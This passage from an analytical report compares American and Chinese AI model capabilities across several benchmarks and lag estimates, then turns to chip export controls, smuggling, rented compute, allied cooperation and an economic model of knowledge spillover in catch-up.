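The lag is the time since an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 145.3, just above Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6), which was nearly four months old. In November Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 145.1. Chinese developers had made no measurable progress on the index since July and were still level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the lag had grown to about seven months. The lag grows every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. A figure taken just after a big Chinese release therefore makes China look closer than it usually is.

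According to Epoch, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average predates K3. The individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2 Thinking is 142.8 to 147.0, a spread equal to between three and four months of progress at the usual pace.

Epoch has a more recent figure for open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 and an average gap of eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would correspond to a lag of about seven months. Both figures can be right because the lag measures only how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level. If the leader makes a large jump, the gap in points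 widens immediately, but the lag does not.

### The American government's estimate

The White House's 2025 AI plan directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI uses a simpler version of the same exam method. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

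p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 has an even chance. That sounds like an enormous gap, yet the model that DeepSeek V4 most resembled, GPT-5, was only eight months old.

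CAISI repeated the exercise for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months.

CAISI has a stake in the outcome, since NIST, its parent agency, describes it as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it chose its benchmarks before it had the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly. Its eight-month estimate is also close to the average that Epoch reached independently.

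### Votes and percentages

The best-known evidence that the gap has closed comes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026 gives the best American model 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported this as a gap of 2.7 percent.

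In an Elo system, the stronger model's expected share of the votes depends only on the difference in ratings, d:

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is 39 and the share is about 0.56, so users would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. This is a slight preference. How far behind China is in time depends on how fast the best rating rises, so the same 39 points could mean a year if the rating rises by that much each year, or a month if it does so each month.

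The 2.7 percent gap is 39 divided by 1,464, and it is meaningless because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any predictions, and the gap would fall to 1.6 percent.

Other percentages have the same or a similar problem. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent in September, after DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7 percent. If Bloomberg and Stanford were using the same scale, the gap would have tripled between March and May and then shrunk again. It is much more likely that they were using different scales.

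### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks and reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks. None covered hacking, biology or very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics.

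Independent testers filled in some of these areas, with very uneven results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Web-page coding, rated by users' votes | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Office work on private files (AA-Briefcase) | 1,543 | 1,574 |
| Simulated attack on a company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploits that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |
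| Hardest research-level problems in FrontierMath | about 39% | close to 90% |

The coding and mathematics results come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, and the office-work scores come from *Kimi K3* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models commercially. The two rows on hacking come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated company had no active defenders, but K3's result would have been remarkable for any model a year earlier.

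Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* K3 was less of a surprise on the ECI. scaling01 used the first available results to estimate a score of 155.5, between the scores of two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. This suggests a lag shorter than the long-run average but within the range Epoch had already recorded. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that this early score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

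scaling01 also calculated K3's lag on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' combined score for ten or so benchmarks, and got only 1.2 to 1.6 months. The same model on the same day was therefore either six weeks or five months behind, depending on the index. More than half the weight of the Intelligence Index was on agent tasks and short coding problems, at which K3 was good.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better still. Released on 23 October, it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, two points more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon or Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, observed that no open-weight model had come so close to the top before. But by 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind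 the best closed models. The article also cited a different index on which K3.1 Pro had reached the level of an American model within 93 days.

### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from easy tests. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on a Princeton mathematics contest for school pupils. On PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent. Averaging many easy tests will produce a small gap however long the lag is. The ECI and CAISI's scale reduce this problem by using item response theory, which accounts for difficulty. This is one reason to prefer them to a plain average.

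PortBench also differs in being private. Once a benchmark is public, its questions or close copies can end up in a model's training data, and developers can train models on similar tasks. DeepSeek's own selection of tests suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which included some tests that DeepSeek could not have seen, estimated the gap at eight months. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. gleech, a researcher who has looked at how Chinese models perform on new material, suspects that they may generalise less well to unfamiliar tasks.

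Secrecy is not the whole explanation, because AA-Briefcase is also fully private and K3 came second on it, only 31 points behind Fable 5. Under the Elo formula, that gap means Fable 5 would be preferred to K3 about 54% of the time. A better explanation is that Chinese developers have nearly caught up in common commercial work, such as building web pages and preparing documents, but are much further behind in the hardest mathematics and in hacking. Users' votes can't fully measure this difference, because almost anyone can say which of two web pages looks better but few people can judge a research-level proof.

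The headline figures don't account for cost. On AA-Briefcase, K3 was more expensive to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, but DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests. These costs are relevant to Parrack's point about how many systems a country can run at once.

The right measure depends on what the lead is for. Votes and everyday tasks are a reasonable guide to who will win customers. The private tests of difficult tasks are more relevant to the dangers that supporters of a lead worry about most, such as the first use of a new hacking capability, and America is clearly ahead on those tests.

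### Is the gap closing?

A long series is available only for the ECI. The think tank SCSP, which Eric Schmidt founded, read the gap in points off Epoch's chart at several dates, so the figures in its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) are approximate. The scores from Artificial Analysis need more caution because the firm keeps changing its index. K3 scored 57 points at release but 44 in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max)*, which uses a later version of the index. The April figure below comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

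| Measure | Earlier | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, lag in months (Epoch AI; scaling01) | 7 on average since 2023 | 4.4–5.3 (July 2026) | Somewhat narrower, within the usual range |
| ECI, gap in points (SCSP) | 26 (September 2023), 3 (January 2025), 9 (November 2025) | 5 (K3 against Fable 5) | Much narrower than in 2023, no steady trend since 2025 |
| ECI, open against closed models (Edwards and Emberson) | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (May 2026) | Slightly wider |
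| CAISI's overall lag (CAISI; CAISI) | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | Narrower |
| Intelligence Index, gap in points (Artificial Analysis; Willison; EconoTimes) | 6 (April 2026), 3 (October 2026) | 11–12 (December 2026) | Narrowed, then widened |
| Users' votes (Caixin Global; The Decoder) | 39 points behind on text (March 2026) | First place on web-page coding (July 2026) | Narrower, at least for coding |

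Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber skills between open-weight and closed models shrank during 2026 (reported in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). K3's results on exploits show that much of the gap remained in July.

Most of the narrowing since 2023 had happened by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Since then the gap has widened and narrowed with each country's releases. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the lag had fallen from two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough to two or three months. He is right that the lag has shrunk, but Epoch's maximum since 2023 is 14 months, and neither Epoch nor CAISI supports a present figure as low as two months. CNAS, in Washington, gave a range of three to 12 months in a report covered by Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026) ("Hawkish US report makes rare admission of defeat on two fronts"). The better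 evidence from 2026 seems to put the lag for publicly available models at four to eight months, with shorter lags in everyday coding and probably longer ones in hard mathematics.

America's lead may grow next. In late November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' outputs. The launch might slip into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months.

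### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these figures depend on what companies choose to release, which is the largest unknown. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Selected partners received it on 7 April, and the public got a related model, Fable 5, only in June. For about three and a half months, then, the public could not use the most capable American model. In later tests by CAISI, Mythos Preview scored 80 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8, which was on public sale.

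If companies in both countries held back their models for equally long, the lag between their public releases would still be about the same as the real lag. scaling01 thinks the American lead is larger than it looks because American companies wait longer to release models, since they do more safety testing and are unsure what the law will let them release. That is plausible, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what models they have in reserve. Anthropic believes the Chinese companies have started to withhold their best models. If a Chinese company kept a strong model for itself or for the state, the public lag would look longer than the real one.

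Mythos Preview also shows how far the lag can differ from catch-up time. scaling01 put the model at about 161 on the ECI and projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would reach that level in late December 2026, eight to nine months after its April release. A projection from the broader Chinese trend gave March 2027, 11 months after the release. Both waits are roughly double K3's lag of about five months. The projections assume that Chinese developers keep improving at their recent pace, with whatever help they now get from American chips and models. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad.

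## What protects the lead: chips, export controls and allied cooperation

Moonshot would slow down without computing power abroad because Chinese companies cannot get enough good chips at home. China has talented researchers and more spare electricity than America, but it cannot yet make advanced AI chips in large numbers. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to these chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He was speaking for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. But he also quoted Xi Jinping, who told the Politburo that April that China was short of "key core technologies".

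### From design to data centre

No country makes an AI chip alone. The first step is design, usually by Nvidia or AMD, though Google and Amazon now design chips for their own data centres. China is less restricted in design than in most later steps. Huawei and Cambricon both design AI chips, but Chhabra estimated that the best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. The two Chinese companies have more difficulty getting their chips made than designing them.

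A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light, and finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes them, and Dutch export restrictions stop it from selling them to China. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Chhabra testified in December 2025 that China was still struggling to make 7-nanometre chips at scale. TSMC had mass-produced that generation since 2018 and had moved on three generations by then. This lead exceeded the National Security Commission's old aim of staying two generations ahead, but it was held by a Taiwanese company using Dutch machines.

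High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make nearly all of it. Anthropic considers China's inability to make this memory at scale a second bottleneck, which would hold back Chinese AI chips even if Chinese factories could make enough processors.

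China does better at the last step, the data centre. Chhabra reported that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. Much of that was wind and solar, which run only part of the time, but China also keeps 80 to 100 percent more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15 percent on American regional grids. Cheap power lets a company make up for weaker chips by running more of them, if it can get enough.

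The bottleneck is in the middle of the chip supply chain, in lithography, fabrication and memory. Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies dominate these steps, so America's lead in models depends heavily on countries that train few leading models.

### What Washington has allowed since 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences for advanced AI chips and much chipmaking equipment bound for China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as growing ever since, "albeit in fits and starts". The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

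Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, such as the H20. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Trump met Xi in South Korea that October. In December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), he announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, pays a 25 percent tariff and sends them on to China. The government probably collects its share through a tariff on imports because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

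The licences have had less effect than either supporters or opponents expected, mainly because of Beijing. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first chips arrived in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. That meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware noted in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

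By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason. The figures are hard to reconcile because, at $25,000 or more per chip, $2.4 billion pays for fewer than 100,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold or the estimate of 600,000 is too high.

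Trump and Xi left technology restrictions, tariffs and rare earths for the next round of talks at their Washington summit on 24 September 2026, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). They extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. They also launched a dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that chips were still in dispute when the two leaders met again on 19 November.

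On that same day a stricter American rule took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the work of the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It also formally repeals Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which the government had never enforced. In early December 2026 the main restrictions were these:

| Goods and destination | Position |
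|---|---|
| Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, to China | Washington has kept them out of its deals with Beijing |
| H200 chips, to China | Case-by-case licences for approved buyers, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Advanced chips, to data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Licence needed; existing services have 90 days to obtain one |
| Advanced chips, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the buyer or its parent company is American |
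| EUV machines, to China | The Netherlands forbids the sale |

### How large the compute gap is

Estimates of America's advantage in compute range from about nine to one to several hundred to one, largely because they count different things.

| Estimate | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Parrack | about 9 to 1 | AI compute in America and in China |
| A study cited by Anthropic | about 11 to 1 | Compute available to each country's AI sector if America tightens its controls |
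| An analysis of company roadmaps cited by Anthropic | 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 | Planned output of Nvidia and of Huawei |
| Chhabra's two figures, multiplied | about 400 to 1 | Output of American-designed and of Chinese chips |

The third row is the usual source for the claim that Huawei will produce 4 percent of Nvidia's aggregate compute in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The figures come from multiplying the number of each chip model a company plans to make by that model's TPP and adding up the results. Huawei could miss or exceed its production targets. TPP also excludes memory and the links between chips, which can leave a fast processor idle. The comparison covers only Huawei and Nvidia, so it omits Cambricon and other Chinese designers, as well as Google's and Amazon's chips.

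Huawei's output can grow even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled in a year and Huawei's rose by 50 percent, Huawei's share would fall from 4 percent to 2 percent.

Chhabra told the Senate that American-designed chips were about four times as capable as Chinese ones and that companies made them in far greater numbers, "likely by two orders of magnitude". By those figures, China produces about a quarter of one percent as much computing power as America. The roadmap analysis implies a far larger share, with Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's total. If Huawei's chips were a quarter as powerful as Nvidia's, it would have to make about one for every six of Nvidia's to reach that share. Counting Google's and Amazon's chips would narrow the disagreement but would be very unlikely to remove it, and the roadmap analysis has the clearer method.

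The ratio of eleven to one is lower because it covers the compute that China's AI companies can use, which includes Nvidia chips they bought legally, smuggled or rented, as well as Huawei's chips. This makes it more relevant to a race between models. To judge the effect of tighter controls, the ratio should be compared with the one expected in the same future year under looser controls. Comparing it with Parrack's estimate of the present advantage, which is only slightly lower, could understate that effect, and the two counts may include different chips.

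None of these ratios translates directly into months of lead. America has perhaps nine times China's compute but leads by only four to eight months in publicly available models, so Chinese developers are either using their chips much better or getting help from elsewhere.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" to China, and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them, and blamed leaks along a "complicated and vast" supply chain. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia had built its business so that it never needed to know where its chips ended up.

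The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is roughly a million chips if each is of the H200's generation and uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The best-known criminal case, in which American prosecutors allege a scheme to divert servers made by the Californian company Supermicro, involves some $2.5 billion of equipment. At about $300,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be fewer than 70,000 chips. If SemiAnalysis is even approximately right, smuggling has supplied China with far more compute than the licensed sales that Washington has debated for a year.

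Renting chips abroad is simpler, since they never enter China. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Much of this business was probably legal, because existing controls depended mainly on where a chip was located. The Commerce Department now partly disputes this, but the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the department's assertions about past arrangements "contestable".

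The November rule requires a licence for chips when the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s. Leading developers train models on hundreds of thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to stop serious training. The rule counts the combined capacity of linked sites, so data centre owners cannot avoid it by dividing the work between them. It also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

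A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training a frontier model but adequately for serving one to users. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond in roughly this way, training at home and running their models overseas. The rule has already had some effect. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that providers have delayed or cancelled since it appeared.

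Enforcement depends on what sellers know or choose to find out. Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies would have to verify the identity and location of people using its advanced chips (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026). The company was under unusual pressure because Huang had resigned that month over allegations that included an affair with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board had reinstated him 11 days later.

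The government has not been consistent either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

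Congress could make the policy harder to reverse by passing a statute, which a later administration could not withdraw as easily as a rule. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government license access to controlled chips over a network. The November rule does something similar indirectly, by controlling the shipment of chips to data centres with Chinese customers. A court might accept this, but a statute would leave less room for argument. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location. If either bill has not become law when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to start again in both chambers.

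### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The most common objection to export controls is that they create the competitors they are meant to prevent. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its engineers then write software for Huawei's chips. This gives Chinese chipmakers income and practice. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may be helping Huawei and Cambricon in a way that subsidies never could. When Huang lobbied Trump for looser controls, he made the related argument that American companies hold back their Chinese rivals by competing abroad.

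James reports that Chinese-made chips had largely taken over the domestic market by the time the H200s arrived. But American controls are only one cause. Beijing began its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the 2022 controls, as Anthropic points out. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing kept most of the chips out to protect its own industry. A government willing to do that will pursue self-sufficiency whether or not America sells. This weakens Huang's case, because sales can't keep China dependent on Nvidia if China refuses to buy.

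Chhabra expects chip sales to China to make matters worse. He compares AI chips to 5G networks, where he says Western suppliers filled the gaps in Chinese technology until Chinese companies could push them out with subsidised prices.

Controls on chips give Huawei more customers, while controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips it can make for them. Chip controls alone would probably strengthen Huawei, so the objection applies best to a policy that has only those. Under both kinds of control, Chinese chipmakers have a large captive market that they cannot fully supply. The roadmap figures suggest that this is roughly their present position.

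Chinese executives mostly describe the controls as painful. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. These executives have a reason to complain because they want to buy more chips, but Moonshot has warned that it may have to release models half as often, which suggests that the shortage is real. Anthropic also notes that those in China who call the controls futile are mainly officials and state media, who have their own reason to say so.

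Some observers also object that a shortage of chips forces Chinese researchers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to such methods, and that a better method is worth more to whoever has more chips. Both points are sound, but they don't show that the leader will keep its methods to itself.

The executives are describing a current shortage, which doesn't show whether the controls will still work in ten years. The long-term drawbacks that Ding warned of would appear only later.

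### Whether the allies hold together

The United States has partly persuaded and partly compelled its allies to cooperate. Its foreign direct product rule applies American law to goods made in other countries with American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some, so TSMC has to follow American rules about Chinese customers whatever the government of Taiwan thinks. The November rule tightens these rules further. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, and there are now fewer ways to prove that a chip is not restricted if its designer is headquartered in China.

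The allied governments have also acted themselves, to different degrees:

- The Netherlands stopped sales of EUV machines to China under pressure from the first Trump administration. In 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's better DUV machines as well.
- Japan placed 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment under licence in 2023.
- Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in 2025.
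- South Korea has done the least by its own law. Samsung and SK Hynix both own memory factories in China and need American permission to send equipment to them.

China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and for a similar or larger share of sales at Tokyo Electron, Japan's biggest equipment maker. Anthropic wants the allies to close the remaining loopholes on DUV machines and to stop servicing the ones China already has. These machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a servicing ban would reduce China's chip output fairly soon. It would also cost ASML income from machines it has already sold, and it would invite retaliation from China, which controls much of the world's supply of rare earths.

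Some export controls need more allied cooperation than others. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, so the Dutch government can keep them from China on its own for as long as it is willing. Japan's Nikon also makes the older DUV machines, so if the Dutch stop selling them and the Japanese do not, China still gets its machines and ASML loses the business. High-bandwidth memory poses a similar problem for South Korea and the United States. In these cases, each government has a reason to wait until it is sure that the others will act.

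American policy in 2026 did little to give them that assurance. Washington was asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up equipment sales while Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from chips sold to China under American licences, with the US Treasury taking a share. It then placed Singapore, which CSET had once listed as a partner for controlling hardware, in a group of countries with a high risk of diversion, and threatened import restrictions against any country that tolerates evasion. Megaspeed's business in the region may justify this. But in about 19 months Washington banned the H20, allowed it, allowed a stronger chip and then tightened the rules again. A government that has seen this might reasonably hesitate before giving up a third of its largest company's sales.

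A lapse in equipment controls would also do the most lasting harm, because an AI chip sold to China is out of date within a few years, while a lithography machine can print chips for decades. Chhabra calls equipment a "decisive point of strategic leverage", and most of the decisions about it rest with the Dutch and Japanese governments as much as with the US government.

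## How a follower catches up, and what changes when AI does the research

Chinese developers have stayed close to the American frontier despite a shortage of chips, partly by learning from American work. Knowledge spillover is the progress a follower gains from the leader's work through publications, copied outputs, hiring or theft. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines spillover and the follower's own research in a single equation, which helps explain why a lead can be hard to enlarge but slow to disappear.

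### Own research and spillover

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures capability on a scale that starts at 0, where AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer. It ends at 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's speed is

dF_B/dt = a_B × e^(γ_B t) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × max(F − F_B, 0)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, and the part after it is spillover.

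- F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and t is the time in months. dF_B/dt is the capability the follower gains per month.
- a_B is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, for a follower at level 0.
- γ_B is the monthly growth rate of its research capacity. In Gan's example, capacity doubles every year.
- φ is the productivity of research done with the help of AI of a given capability. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
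- δ is the share of the gap that spillover closes each month, 10.6 percent in the example. The "max" makes spillover zero if the follower overtakes, since it then has nothing to copy.

The follower in the example starts six months behind, a gap of 0.058 on the scale. At first it gains about 0.0062 a month from spillover (0.106 × 0.058) and about 0.0014 from its own research, so spillover accounts for 81 percent of its initial progress.

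Suppose the leader now halts. The follower might seem to need six months to draw level, but Gan finds that it needs 12, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The effect is easiest to see if the follower's own research stays at a constant speed a. With a gap of G, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

A follower that is six units behind might gain one unit a month, 0.8 from spillover and 0.2 from its own research. If spillover shrinks in proportion to the gap, the follower covers the first three units in a little under four months and the last three in a little over eight. By the end, it gains barely more than 0.2 units a month. A follower that has kept pace mostly by copying will therefore take longer to catch up than its lag suggests.

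Gan also varies how much the follower relies on spillover, always starting it six months behind:

| Spillover's share of initial progress | Speed of own research, compared with the leader's | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 71% | 6.0 |
| 0% | 100% (same compute) | 4.4 |

A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in less than six months, even without spillover from the leader, because it repeats the leader's work with more chips than the leader had at the time.

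Gan calculated the 81 percent from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. None of these numbers is an estimate for China. In the simpler version of the model, with the same catch-up time, spillover's share would be 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured the share directly.

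China may also be stronger in its own research than Gan's follower. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles research speed. If compute were the only difference between the two countries, the leader would need nearly 60 times the follower's compute for the follower to do research at 13 percent of the leader's speed. Parrack's estimate of nine to one would put the follower at about a third of the leader's speed, between the 27 and 42 percent rows of the table, and it would catch up in roughly eight or nine months. This is only a rough guide, because Parrack counted all AI compute, not just the compute researchers use.

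The equation also suggests why a large advantage in compute has produced such a modest lead. While both countries keep moving, a wider gap increases spillover, which speeds up the follower until it matches the leader's speed. If the leader moves at a constant speed ν, the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ. A faster leader gets a larger gap, but the gap still stops growing eventually. Halving δ doubles the final gap.

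Policy can slow the growth of the follower's research capacity or reduce spillover. In Gan's full model, halving that growth, as tighter chip controls might do, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, while halving spillover lengthens it to 14.9. He doesn't estimate how hard either would be. A government can reduce spillover only by acting on separate channels, some of which it would not want to close.

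### Open work and falling costs

Researchers who publish a method or a model's weights give them to everyone, including rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that developers openly released 65.7 percent of new foundation models (large general-purpose ones) in 2023, up from 44.4 percent in 2022. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, other developers quickly built a family of models from them.

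Newcomers can learn quickly from open work. In November 2025, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, observed that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to come close to the best open models, and that some had started their programmes after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison, 2025). But this does not mean they had caught up with American companies' closed models, and some of what they learned came from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

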